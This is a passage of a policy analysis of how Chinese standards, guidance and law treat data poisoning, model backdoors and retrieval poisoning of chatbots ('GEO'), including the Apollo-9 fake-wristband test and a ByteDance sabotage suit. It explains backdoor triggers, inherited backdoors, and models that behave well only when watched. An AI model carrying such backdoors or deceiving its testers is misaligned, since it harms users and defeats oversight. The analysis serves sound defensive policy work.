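| Defects and backdoors | Inherent: AI systems | Someone embeds a backdoor in the toolkits, libraries or interfaces used to build models | Openness about how systems work; labels on output; detection of attacks on platforms that host several models |
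| Supply chain | Inherent: AI systems | Other countries cut off chips, software or tools | Attention to the security of chips, software, tools, computing power and data sources; repair of known vulnerabilities |
| Flaws in reused models | Application: cyberspace | A security flaw in a foundation model passes to models built on it | Protection against tampering while a model is running; safeguards on sensitive data in output |

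The description of poisoning resembles the one in TC260's 2019 white paper, including the remark that it interferes with a model's probability distribution. Of the matching advice, only the recommendation to use good data and filter out wrong data is very relevant to the attack, and it closely follows the data quality duty in the Interim Measures. A developer could follow all of this advice and still train a coding assistant on the forum tutorial with the odd comment and the security hole.

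TC260's framework mentions backdoors twice, once in toolkits and once in model parameters. An engineer who audits a toolkit's code has some chance of finding a backdoor, but can't find one in a model's parameters by reading them. TC260's countermeasures for toolkit backdoors are poorly matched to the risk. One is labelling a chatbot's answers as AI-generated, which doesn't show whether the software used to train the chatbot was safe.

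TC260's table pairs flaws in reused models with the only countermeasure that mentions tampering with a model. That countermeasure would help little there, because guarding a model while it runs doesn't remove a flaw that was present when the company downloaded it. The mismatch may be careless cross-referencing, and the table doesn't support strong conclusions.

The supply chain entry, like the clause in TC260-003 from February 2024, mainly concerns export restrictions. The countermeasure adds data sources, which TC260-003 left out, to the list of things to protect, but still omits pre-trained weights.

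The document gives some of its more useful advice elsewhere. Developers should secure their training environments, track versions of products and datasets, and be able to roll a commercial product back to an earlier version. Service providers should check developers' statements of responsibility, so that responsibility can be traced through every model a service builds on. They should also report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

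TC260 also suggested using digital certificates to label AI systems that serve the public. A certificate could let users confirm who runs a chatbot. It would show which model is running only if it also included something like a hash of the weights, which TC260 did not propose.

### What changed in version 2.0

CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, working with research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0, like version 1.0, is a TC260 technical document.

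SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes an update that keeps the original structure and adds detail throughout. A new third class, derivative risks, covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and energy use. Poisoning is still a data risk, and Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) lists it alongside privacy leaks.

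The practical advice changed more. Version 1.0 had separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users. Version 2.0 organises them by stage, from research and development to everyday use, with more than 30 measures in all. Geopolitechs gives several examples that bear on integrity:

- During development, companies prepare a way to return to an earlier version of the model.
- Before deployment, they check third-party tools for vulnerabilities.
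- While the service is running, they keep logs.

A company that followed this advice for its coding assistant might later learn that a certain comment made the assistant write insecure code. Engineers could then search the logs for the comment, find out which customers had received bad code, and switch to an older model. The logs alone would probably not have revealed the backdoor, because a request containing an odd comment looks much like any other. The tool check could catch a compromised training library but not poisoned data.

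### Open models and inherited flaws

Version 1.0 mentioned the danger of building on a flawed foundation model but did not connect it with open-source models. TC260 mainly encouraged open source, because sharing technology would make China's AI supply chain more secure.

Version 2.0 includes a direct warning about open models. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models in China, where the government has generally supported them. They describe concerns that defects in an open base model could spread and grow as others fine-tune and deploy it, and that criminals could more easily train "malicious models".

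Only the first is necessarily a problem of model integrity. A criminal who modifies a model to write scam emails is misusing it, but the model works as the criminal intends. The two problems overlap if the criminal uploads the altered model and other people download it thinking it is the original.

Inherited backdoors are a realistic concern because fine-tuning on clean data may only weaken them. If 50 companies fine-tuned the same backdoored base model, many of their products could keep some version of the backdoor. The companies might also fine-tune on similar public data, so their products could fail in similar ways.

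The proposed technical countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it is vague. The drafters could have suggested specific measures, such as having developers publish a hash for every model they release and tell users when they find a backdoor. Telling users would be harder to do well, since developers often don't know who has downloaded their models.

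### How the grading works

Version 2.0 introduces five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A system's level depends on what people use it for, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. For example, a program that helps one shop write product descriptions should rank well below one that helps hospitals across the country choose treatments. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the scheme to their field.

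These factors measure how much harm a system might do if it went wrong, but give little indication of how likely it is that someone has tampered with it. Suppose two hospitals use the same open-weight model to summarise patient records, but one downloaded it from the developer and the other from an unknown uploader. Both systems would get the same grade on these factors. A health regulator could fix this by adding provenance as a factor when it adapts the scheme.

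The scheme could also underrate a model that many small services share. TC260's planned grading standard covers AI *applications*. If a regulator grades each application separately, it might rate a hundred minor ones as low risk, even though one backdoor in their shared model would affect all of them. The drafters could avoid this by counting all of a model's downstream users when they measure scale.

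### From the framework to standards

No company has to follow either version. In *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, the lawyer Mark (2024) describes version 1.0 as non-binding but helpful guidance. The framework matters mainly because the same committee uses it to plan standards, some of which become part of filing.

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)", which set out the existing and future standards needed to put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer report that by October some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were final and in effect.

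The framework's influence on the poisoning and backdoor clauses is harder to judge. Both clauses were missing from the spring 2024 drafts of the national standards. Version 1.0 named both threats that September, and the clauses appeared in the final texts of April 2025. The timing is consistent with influence, but many of the same organisations worked on all these texts, so the framework may have recorded a change in their thinking rather than caused it.

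Several other documents were on the way by the middle of 2026:

| Document | Legal force | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's standard on classifying and grading AI applications | National standard, probably recommended | TC260 was recruiting drafters in September 2025 |
| TC260's general guide to using AI securely | Non-binding guide | Draft for comment, January 2026 |
| CAICT's standard on managing the risks of AI systems | Industry standard, recommended | Project under way by January 2026 |
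| Standard on the basic security of AI agents | Mandatory | Ordered in June 2026, with 18 months for drafting |

Judging by their titles, none of these is mainly about model integrity, though the draft guide includes a check for backdoors. The agent standard could matter most because it is mandatory. A backdoored agent can do more damage than a backdoored chatbot because the agent can run commands or send messages without anyone reading its output first.

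In July 2025 the industry ministry's AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, published a plan for AI safety standards in industry and information technology, separate from TC260's plan. The two plans could produce two sets of requirements for the same model, but they could also fill each other's gaps, since the filing system that TC260 mostly serves covers only services offered to the public.

### Who the state drafters are

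A fairly small group of state bodies appears repeatedly in these texts. Zhongguancun Laboratory led the drafting of GB/T 45652, working with CNCERT/CC and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. The Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security has also helped draft AI standards, which gives the police ministry a part in a process that the internet regulator leads.

The drafting group can be broad. For the January 2026 guide, TC260's secretariat names 22 organisations, starting with the Electronics Standardization Institute. The list also includes Zhongguancun Laboratory, CNCERT/CC, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, two large state banks, six technology companies, and technical centres that serve the health, education, transport and emergency management authorities.

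The division of labour is loose. CAICT, for example, both writes guidance and runs tests. This helps because people who have tried to test a model know which requirements are realistic. But some of the bodies that decide what counts as a good test may also run the tests, and they have little reason to write a standard that exposes the limits of their own methods.

### CAICT's guidance and tests

In December 2024 CAICT published *人工智能风险治理报告*, which offered companies a framework for identifying, assessing and responding to AI risks. Its longer *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, published in January 2026, gives advice to companies that develop, deploy or use models.

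The 2026 report treats poisoned data as one form of "toxic data", along with bias, private information and falsehoods. CAICT warns that a model can absorb and amplify all of these, and that training data may contain malicious backdoors. The report's main example is a study by researchers at Tsinghua University, who found that up to 46.6 percent of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models was polluted. A model's vocabulary is the set of words and word fragments into which it divides text.

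That figure isn't evidence of sabotage. CAICT describes the Tsinghua team's related detection method as a way to remove violent, discriminatory or sensitive content. The method could clean up a dataset full of spam, but it would be much less useful against the forum tutorial, where ordinary words are dangerous only in combination.

CAICT is more helpful on companies that build on other people's models. These companies often don't know what data, software or parameters went into the model, so they can only add safeguards afterwards, such as a filter or a database of trusted facts. CAICT concludes that such companies can't effectively prevent risks that come from inside the model.

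If CAICT is right, many of the companies that GB/T 45654 requires to inspect their models for backdoors are badly placed to do so. A model's developer could inspect it better because the developer has the training records.

CAICT's main testing project is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it launched through an industry alliance with more than 30 organisations. It contains over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, including adversarial inputs and hidden instructions. The items cover more than 30 types of problem, grouped under legal and political red lines, data security, and social ethics. A 2025 update reorganised the framework into five areas: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

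For models that write code, CAICT made a separate set of more than 15,000 items from fragments of real open-source projects. It covers nine programming languages and 13 kinds of attack. The tester adds malicious instructions to see how the model responds.

These tests are useful for checking whether a user can talk a model into misbehaving. CAICT's descriptions don't mention tests for poisoning or backdoors, and the code tests seem poorly suited to finding them. They check whether a coding assistant resists an obviously malicious instruction, but a backdoored assistant writes insecure code in response to a harmless-looking comment.

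CAICT's AI institute found that language models produced false or unfounded statements in more than 10 percent of outputs, and models handling several kinds of media did so in more than 30 percent. It gives no comparable rate for hidden behaviour.

To find models that behave well only when watched, CAICT's report recommends misleading a model about whether it is in training, under test or in real use, and setting traps that look like routine tasks. CAICT presents these methods as ways to catch deception by the model itself. They could also reveal a backdoor triggered by a sign that testing has ended, but not one triggered by a secret phrase.

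### Integrity checks in power plants

The clearest integrity measure in CAICT's report comes from the energy industry. Energy companies require AI modules in new smart power plants and coal-processing projects to have runtime detection of abnormal behaviour, model integrity checks, and a safe way to return to an earlier version.

These features complement each other. If the integrity check showed that somebody had altered the model file, operators could restore a clean copy. The check would miss a backdoor in the original, but operators might still notice the model behaving strangely.

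CAICT does not describe how the integrity check works or which rule requires it. Still, power companies seem to be running a check that GB/T 45654 doesn't require for public chatbots. They have good reason to, since a bad instruction could damage equipment or set off a chain of accidents.

Elsewhere CAICT's advice is mostly good software practice. CAICT says companies should take container images (the packaged software they run on servers) only from trusted sources and scan them regularly. Tencent has a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. Tencent also keeps an inventory of the components it uses, so its engineers would know where to look if one turned out to be compromised.

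CAICT also admits that companies share too little information about vulnerabilities and past incidents, so a company under attack often can't learn from what happened to others. CAICT is building a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security firms and independent researchers can report. Listing known triggers would be especially useful, since everyone using the same base model could test for a trigger that one company had found. CAICT hasn't said that the database will include them.

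### What companies gain from helping to draft

The companies covered by these rules contribute to most of them. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft GB/T 45654. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to version 2.0 of the framework, and both companies helped with the January 2026 guide. CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for supporting its latest report. Companies were already involved in 2020, when Wei and colleagues had Baidu and Tencent among their partners.

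There are good reasons for these companies to help write the rules. Few people outside them have trained a very large model, so officials working alone might demand a test that nobody can perform. Companies may also be quicker to follow a rule they helped write.

They could steer the drafting away from anything they might fail. Some features of the final standards would suit them, such as the optional item on poisoned data and a backdoor assessment based only on paperwork.

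But they added the backdoor duty itself and increased tenfold the number of source records an assessor checks. These changes would be hard to explain if companies were simply weakening the text. No published record shows who proposed which change, so industry capture is plausible but unproven.

GB/T 45654 requires developers to inspect only the models behind their own public services. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release many models with open weights, but the standard gives them no duties to companies that download those weights. A requirement to sign open-weight models, or to inspect them before release, would fall directly on such developers.

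Customers have different interests from developers. A bank that buys a model wants to know whether it has a backdoor, and does not pay directly for the developer's testing. The January 2026 guide, which two banks helped to draft, has a more specific timetable for checks than GB/T 45654. This is only one example, and the timetable was probably easier to agree on because the guide is voluntary and aimed at organisations that use AI.

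Industry influence would matter less if independent assessors checked the results. Under the filing system, a company can assess itself against a standard it helped to write. The industry alliance behind CAICT's benchmark also runs voluntary safety commitments, which 22 companies have signed. In July 2025, 18 companies published 43 examples of how they were meeting the commitments, including on model and data security. CAICT suggests that trials in controlled environments and work with third parties could verify such disclosures.

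## Warnings, cases and binding law, 2024–2026

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of sabotaging a model in the summer of 2024 while a team was still training it. Outside assessors would have been little help because they mostly see a finished service. Since then, Chinese officials and journalists have stretched the word 投毒 (poisoning) to cover fake product reviews and compromised software, and regulators have mainly punished lies in marketing. Binding law has developed more slowly. The clearest duty to prevent data poisoning took effect on 15 July 2026 and applies only to companion chatbots.

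### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, after a report of a security lapse spread on WeChat, ByteDance said an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer. According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company denied that this had affected its live services or any other commercial project. It also responded to an online rumour that the incident had hit more than 8,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and cost millions of dollars, calling it exaggerated.

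A month later ByteDance was suing a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian, whom it had dismissed in August. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that Tian tampered with a research project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Wang and Jin, in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*, report that the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing had accepted the civil suit. No judgment or settlement seems to have become public since, so the tampering remains ByteDance's allegation.

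If the account is accurate, this was model tampering rather than data poisoning, because the intern changed code, not training data. A civil claim of this kind normally requires proof of fault, loss and a causal link between them. The obvious criminal provision is Article 286 of the Criminal Law, which covers anyone who, in breach of state rules, deletes, alters or adds to the data or programs in a computer system with serious consequences. The worst cases carry more than five years in prison. The article doesn't require unauthorized access, so it can apply to an insider who had permission to open the files. The press reports mention only the civil suit.

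Both routes work better against crude sabotage than against a backdoor. An intern who wrecks a training run causes an immediate loss that the company can add up. If the intern plants a backdoor instead, the model keeps working normally, so there may be no "serious consequences" to point to until somebody uses the trigger. The cost of retraining might count, but only once the company has found the backdoor.

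The standards would not have helped much either. GB/T 45654 doesn't apply to internal projects, and its rule on separating the training environment doesn't stop someone who already works inside it.

### Poisoning, pollution and state security

On 5 August 2025, the Ministry of State Security warned about training data of mixed quality, containing false information, invented stories and biased views, which is a much broader problem than sabotage. The warning also included figures on false text, which probably come from a study of medical misinformation. Zou reports that the ministry also described "recursive pollution", in which false text written by AI enters the training data of later models and the errors build up.

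All of this can happen without an attacker. Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, defined AI data pollution for Zou as training content that is wrong, incomplete, biased or deliberately manipulated. Only deliberate manipulation is poisoning. Shen added that malicious acts were usually isolated rather than part of a conspiracy.

Zhang Xi, the Beijing cybersecurity professor who dismissed manual inspection as unworkable, blamed a shortage of Chinese-language material. By Zhang's figures, Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of the world's large-model datasets, so Chinese developers fall back on machine translation and synthetic text. Zhang also warned of hostile campaigns to plant content contrary to "core socialist values", citing foreign models that had produced separatist content about Tibet. That example is weak evidence of poisoning, because a model trained on ordinary foreign writing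 about Tibet could easily produce such content.

The ministry proposed stricter supervision of data sources under existing laws, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. Zhang went further and wanted malicious poisoning made a crime, and developers, data suppliers and operators held liable if their negligence lets contaminated data through.

The ministry's second warning came on 21 April 2026, according to *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, an article by the trade newsletter Data Yuan (数据猿). It described a hidden industry that sells poisoning as a service. The ministry said hostile foreign forces were using generative engine optimization (GEO) to make chatbots repeat rumours and distorted facts. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an incident record with an AI-written summary, mentions backdoors as well as false data. Neither account names a model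 found to contain such a backdoor.

The English vocabulary became muddled too. The headline of Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026) suggests that attackers use AI to poison data, when the ministry was mainly worried about data that poisons AI. (In practice GEO sellers do both, since they have chatbots write the planted articles.)

In June the ministry used "poisoning" in yet another sense. GMT8 Press' *Software "Supply Chain Poisoning" is gaining momentum* (2026) summarises an alert about attackers who had compromised open-source software repositories and commercial tools to steal passwords and data or to run their own code on victims' machines. Such an attack could lead to model tampering if the compromised software were a training library, but otherwise it is ordinary hacking with no particular connection to AI.

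By the middle of 2026, 投毒 ("poisoning") could mean a planted training example, a fake review, an altered model or a malicious software package. Each needs a different defence. Checking a package's digital signature, for example, does not stop fake reviews.

### The wristband that did not exist

The fake review is what most people in China probably now think of, because of state television. On 15 March 2026 the annual consumer rights programme on China Central Television showed an undercover test of a GEO tool called 力擎 (Liqing). Data Yuan describes how it worked:

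1. The testers invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life.
2. The tool generated dozens of product reviews, satisfied customers' comments and industry rankings.
3. The testers had these published on news sites, blogs, question-and-answer sites and social media.
4. Within hours or days, several leading Chinese chatbots were recommending the wristband, sometimes repeating the invented features word for word.

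Given the speed, the chatbots had almost certainly looked the articles up, which makes this retrieval poisoning. A search index can take in new pages within hours, but developers don't retrain and release a large model that quickly.

Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the state institute CAICT, made the same distinction in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily. To avoid putting every case "in the same basket", Lian first asked whether the problem arose during training or while the model was gathering material for an answer. Lian compared a GEO seller's work to supplying the model with a doctored reference room rather than changing what it had learned. If many pages from seemingly different sources repeat a claim in a tidy format, the model is likely to present it as a consensus.

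Wang Sheng of People's Daily Online added, however, that many planted articles never influence a chatbot's answers. The operator collects pages in advance, then cleans, sorts and weights them, rather than having the chatbot search the whole web for each question. The sources listed under an answer may also not be the ones that determined it, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove which article caused the harm.

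The invented product made the test easier. An attacker promoting a real wristband would have to compete with genuine reviews, but nobody else had written about the Apollo-9. Beijing Youth Daily gives a more realistic example. An obscure brand of the liquor baijiu planted articles on minor websites ranking it above Moutai and Wuliangye, and several chatbots then listed it among the ten best brands.

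A provider can often tell whether the poison is in the search results or in the model by turning off web search and asking again. If the chatbot then has no information about the Apollo-9, its weights are probably clean. The 2025 standards would have missed the poisoned search results, because providers following GB/T 45652 look for poison in training data and those following GB/T 45654 look for backdoors in the model.

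But planted pages can reach the training data later. Lian warns of a "synthetic consensus" (合成共识), in which AI-written articles spread, models retrieve and cite them, and developers eventually train on the results. A future model could learn the Apollo-9's imaginary features this way, since for a while the planted articles were the only text about it. The model would be less likely to recommend the Apollo-9 in answer to a general question about wristbands, because there is a lot of other text about them. Since March, people have also published plenty of text describing the Apollo-9 as a fake.

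### What GEO sellers offer

The broadcast seems to have promoted the trade as well as shaming it. Wang Dingtao, who follows the business for an industry alliance in Beijing, told Beijing Youth Daily that after March it became clearer that companies want chatbots to find them, mention them and describe them favourably. Some sellers that used to offer to influence a model's answers have changed their language and now offer "source management" or more accurate "brand cognition".

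A seller agrees with the client which chatbots to target and which questions matter, collects the client's publicity material, and has articles written and published. An employee of one GEO firm said it mainly used paid articles on trade and local news sites, to which models give more weight, and bloggers' accounts on big portals, which are cheaper and take material that news sites would reject. The seller asks the chatbot about the product before and after publication, and the job counts as done if the brand now appears.

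Many of the clients are small or new brands that can't afford normal advertising. Health products, therapy devices and cosmetics are common because margins are high and industry standards are loose. Bad advice about these products can also hurt people.

In *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？*, Gu (2026) found packages priced from 9.9 yuan to several thousand, some promising a place in the top three. Gu argues that such promises are close to meaningless because the answer changes with the model, the wording and the account, so the client is buying a probability that nobody has properly measured. Screenshots don't prove that a package works, because even if a chatbot mentions a brand in only 10 percent of its answers, a seller who asks 20 times has about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one answer that mentions it.

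The size of the harm is also unclear. Data Yuan says consumer complaints about fake products and services recommended by AI have risen 47 percent since 2025 and that 80 percent of them involve GEO poisoning, but gives no source for either figure.

### Campaigns and fines

In the first half of 2026, the central cyberspace office launched a campaign against abuses of AI applications, including data poisoning. According to Data Yuan, its other targets included failures to file models and unsafe training data. On 23 April, the market regulator made poisoning and illegal AI advertising one of its six priorities for online advertising that year. It planned to act against GEO poisoning, unlabelled AI celebrity endorsements and mass-produced fake articles.

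Two local market regulators have since fined GEO firms 50,000 yuan each. 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026) describes the first case. Inspectors from Beijing's Chaoyang district visited Baifu on 21 May and found six plaques on the office wall, with titles such as "most influential brand in China's GEO industry". No registered body had awarded the plaques, and Baifu had paid 2,400 yuan to have them made.

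Baifu's website claimed an overall score of 99.6, a 49 percent market share and a 99 percent renewal rate. The company had adapted these numbers from competitors' publicity, then paid media agents to spread them so that chatbots would rank Baifu higher. It had provided GEO services to 27 businesses and could not show that what it published for them was true. It had chatbots such as Doubao write the copy, then placed it unchecked until the client reached the agreed top three or top five.

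Baifu apologised, but said the case concerned only its own publicity and had not harmed any client. Much of the evidence fits that description. The inspectors described how the company influenced chatbots for its clients, but the clearest violations were of a kind that any business with a fake certificate could commit.

The second case comes closer to punishing an attack on a chatbot. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a small Shenzhen firm used a "GEO analysis system" to probe models for the kinds of content they favored. The firm then invented industry scores and posted them on several social platforms. The regulator found false promotion under Article 8 of the Interim Provisions on online unfair competition and Article 9 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The violation was therefore the invented scores, and probing a chatbot this way may well be legal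 if everything the firm then publishes is true.

These fines are unlikely to deter the industry. Data Yuan found GEO packages advertised at 6,000 yuan a year, so the fees from nine such customers would cover one fine. Damage to a firm's reputation may matter more, since Baifu's clients now know it invented its market share figure.

There is little evidence of police action. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (2026), a blogger's post on the Sina portal, mentions that Shanghai police solved what it calls China's first case of AI-made rumours used to smear a carmaker. The offence, as described, was spreading lies about a company with the help of AI, whether or not a chatbot repeated them. Nothing suggests that anyone altered a model.

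### Voluntary standards and trusted sources

CAICT has been working on a softer approach. In early 2026 it held seminars and working groups with more than 20 companies, universities and research bodies, according to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*. Participants discussed fake data, forged sources and minimum expectations for truthful, traceable content. Proposals included a first round of credibility evaluations of GEO services in the first quarter of the year and adding clauses on AI data poisoning to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law.

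This kind of evaluation would be voluntary. It could help an honest client choose a seller if the evaluator checks a sample of published claims against evidence. It would not affect the seller of a 9.9-yuan package, who has no reputation to protect.

Chatbot providers can do more, because they choose what their models look up. Lian recommends defences at three stages. When collecting data, providers should audit sources and isolate unusual batches. When retrieving pages, they should rank sources by reliability, give less weight to repetitive low-quality ones and look for conflicting evidence. When answering questions about medicine, finance, public safety or major purchases, they should not base a firm conclusion on a single source, and a person should review risky cases.

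Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association says DeepSeek already ranks its sources. It puts government sites, brands' registered official sites, authoritative reports and central media first, uses licensed local and trade media as support, and treats bloggers without a news licence as high-risk. This ranking should stop the cheapest campaigns, but it would do less about paid articles on local news sites, which are what the better GEO firms sell.

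Some people in the news industry want the government to go further and issue a whitelist of approved sources, like the existing list of outlets whose news other sites may republish. They stand to gain from one. Wang Sheng, whose employer would surely be on the list, called the exposé good news for the media because models would rely more on carefully checked sources. A whitelist would make retrieval poisoning harder, but it would also stop chatbots from citing an accurate blogger who contradicts an official outlet.

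### Who is liable for a planted review

In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026), Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, competition law scholars at Nankai University, argue that existing law already covers the most obvious forms of GEO poisoning, contrary to the common complaint that no law does. The Advertising Law covers false commercial advertisements, and the Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers false or misleading promotion more generally. They consider it normal competition for a company to publish true, checkable information so that chatbots will find it, even in large amounts.

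A regulator can prove false promotion by showing that a company invented the ranking and published it. The regulator doesn't have to prove that a chatbot repeated the lie or that a customer believed it. The chatbot's answers affect only how serious the case is. This avoids the hardest problem of evidence, which is that a chatbot that recommends a product today may not do so tomorrow.

The same law forbids companies to use technical means to obstruct or damage other companies' online services, but this ban is much harder to apply. Chen and Zhu point out that when a chatbot cites a false article, its operation has not necessarily been interfered with in the legal sense. They would want statistics from repeated tests at different times, unusual citation records and logs of what the seller published. Regulators may be less strict, since IT之家 reports that in the Baifu case they concluded that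 the company had disrupted the normal operation of AI search products.

Lawyers disagree about cases where nothing is plainly false. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told Beijing Youth Daily that the only test of "poison" is whether the information is untrue. Chen and Zhu think a seller can also mislead by selecting favourable facts and repeating them until a chatbot reaches a one-sided conclusion. For example, a hundred accurate articles about how quickly a kettle boils could produce a misleading recommendation if its handle tends to break. Chen and Zhu's view fits the law better because the statute covers "misleading" as well as false promotion, but regulators would have to judge the whole campaign rather than one article.

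The proposed approach would allocate responsibility according to how much each party controlled, gained and could foresee, and how far it was to blame. The table applies this approach to a batch of fake kettle reviews.

| Party | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| The kettle maker (client) | Usually bears the main responsibility if it ordered the false claims, or knew about them and let them continue |
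| The GEO agency | Liable in its own right if it invented the claims, or knew they were false and helped; providing only a "technical service" is no defence |
| The website that published the reviews | Depends on its legal status and its ability to manage content; it has to meet its duties to deal with illegal information |
| The chatbot provider | Not liable for everything it cites, but not excused by neutrality; it must meet its legal duties on training data and illegal content |

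The last row is the most open to dispute. Chen and Zhu treat screening retrieved pages and checking medical or financial sources as improvements providers can make according to the risk, not as settled legal duties. A customer who bought a dangerous kettle on a chatbot's advice would therefore have a clearer case against the kettle's maker than against the chatbot's provider.

Deleting the original reviews may not fix the problem, since other sites may have copied them. Chen and Zhu want everyone in the chain to correct what they control, and regulators to test the result over time. A few clean tests prove little, as with a repaired backdoor. If a chatbot still repeats the false claim in 5 percent of its answers, ten tests have about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of all coming back clean. Chen and Zhu also ask agencies, websites and AI providers to record what was published, where and when,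 which would serve the same purpose as the provenance records in GB/T 45652.

Unfair competition law leaves a large gap in protecting models because it governs businesses competing in a market. It would not normally apply to someone who plants false history for political reasons or hides a backdoor in a coding dataset. Criminal law doesn't obviously cover these cases either. Someone who posts a poisoned tutorial on a public forum has not altered any data inside the developer's computers, because the developer copied the tutorial onto them.

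Prosecutors might compare data poisoning to a guiding case from the Supreme People's Court in which officials in Xi'an blocked the intakes of air-quality monitors with cotton, making the readings falsely clean. The court treated this as damaging a computer system, although nobody had hacked one. Poisoned web pages similarly corrupt a system through its inputs. But a court might well reject the comparison, because the officials tampered with the monitoring equipment itself, while posting on a forum involves no tampering. For that reason, Zhang Xi's call for a specific offence makes some sense.

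### What binding law requires of providers

The law places more explicit duties on providers than on people who poison data. Of the three texts that have taken effect since the start of 2025, the only one that mentions poisoning has the lowest legal rank and sets the smallest fines in its own text.

| Text | In force | What it adds | Maximum company fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Data Security Management Regulations (State Council) | 1 January 2025 | Article 19: providers of generative AI services must strengthen the security of training data and its processing, and prevent and handle data security risks | 1 million yuan |
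| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | 1 January 2026 | Article 20: the state supports AI research and strengthens risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision | None for Article 20; 10 million yuan for the gravest failures of network security |
| Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI services | 15 July 2026 | Article 11: providers must prevent data poisoning and tampering when they process training data | 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people's lives or health are harmed |

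Article 19 of the network data regulations has the widest reach because it applies to generative AI services in general. Poisoning is a data security risk on any normal reading, so a provider that ignored obvious signs of it would probably be in breach. Article 9 of the regulations requires everyone who processes network data to protect it from tampering, using measures such as access control and backups. A model's weights are electronic data, so this may be the closest that binding law comes to requiring providers to protect them. The regulations don't specify how a provider should check its training data or weights.

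The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law is a statement of policy. It requires the government to strengthen supervision but gives providers no new duties. The law's higher fines matter more, because they apply to failures such as leaving a network open to intruders, who could then tamper with a model. The maximum fine of 10 million yuan, however, is for disasters such as a critical infrastructure system losing its main functions.

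The third text is the most specific. The CAC and four other government bodies issued the measures on 10 April 2026, a date Han Kun also gives. The law firm City-Yuwa published a full Japanese translation (2026). Article 11(2) requires providers to clean and label their training data in line with national rules, make it more transparent and reliable, and prevent data poisoning, data tampering and similar acts. This appears to be the first binding Chinese rule on generative AI to use the term "data poisoning".

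Other parts of Article 11 support this duty. Providers must use data from lawful sources, assess the safety of synthetic data before training on it, and routinely inspect their training data. The article also calls for adversarial training, which means training a model on difficult or hostile examples so that it responds more safely. This helps against users who try to provoke bad answers, but it does little against a backdoor whose trigger the developers don't know.

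Like the recommended standards, the measures don't define poisoning or set a detection rate. But for the services they cover, they may have made the optional item on poisoned data in GB/T 45652 compulsory in practice. A companion chatbot provider that skipped the item would now struggle to explain how it was meeting its legal duty.

They also require providers to carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch a service, change it substantially, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment must cover how they handled training data. The provincial office reviews the reports on paper every year and can inspect a provider on site if necessary, and app stores must check that an app has been assessed before they list it. A well-presented report may be enough to pass a review based only on documents, as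 with backdoor inspections under GB/T 45654.

Under Article 30, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws and regulations. If those set no penalty, regulators use the measures' own, starting with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and can also order it to stop the service. A provider that badly neglected its training data might therefore face the higher maximum fine in the network data regulations, which is one million yuan.

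In *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, Duball presents the measures as part of an international response to the harm that companion chatbots can cause. The poisoning clause is a small part of the measures, which deal mostly with topics such as emotional dependence, children and users at risk of suicide.

The drafters also narrowed the scope. The draft that the CAC published in December 2025, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, covered any public service that imitates a human personality and interacts emotionally with people. The final Article 2 requires the emotional interaction to be continuous, and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research that don't involve such interaction. The final rules might or might not cover a general chatbot that someone confides in every night. They do not cover one that answers a question about which wristband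 to buy, and Article 11 would not have covered the Apollo-9 articles anyway, because it concerns only training data.

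## How the Chinese requirements compare with Western ones

Providers of companion chatbots in China have had a legal duty to prevent data poisoning since July 2026. The closest European rule also mentions poisoning, but its first deadline is in December 2027, and the main American texts are voluntary. None of the Western texts has an explicit equivalent of the Chinese clause on inspecting models for backdoors. The Western texts are stronger on simpler protections, such as dated records of where data came from and hashes that show whether somebody has altered a model.

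### Legal force and dates

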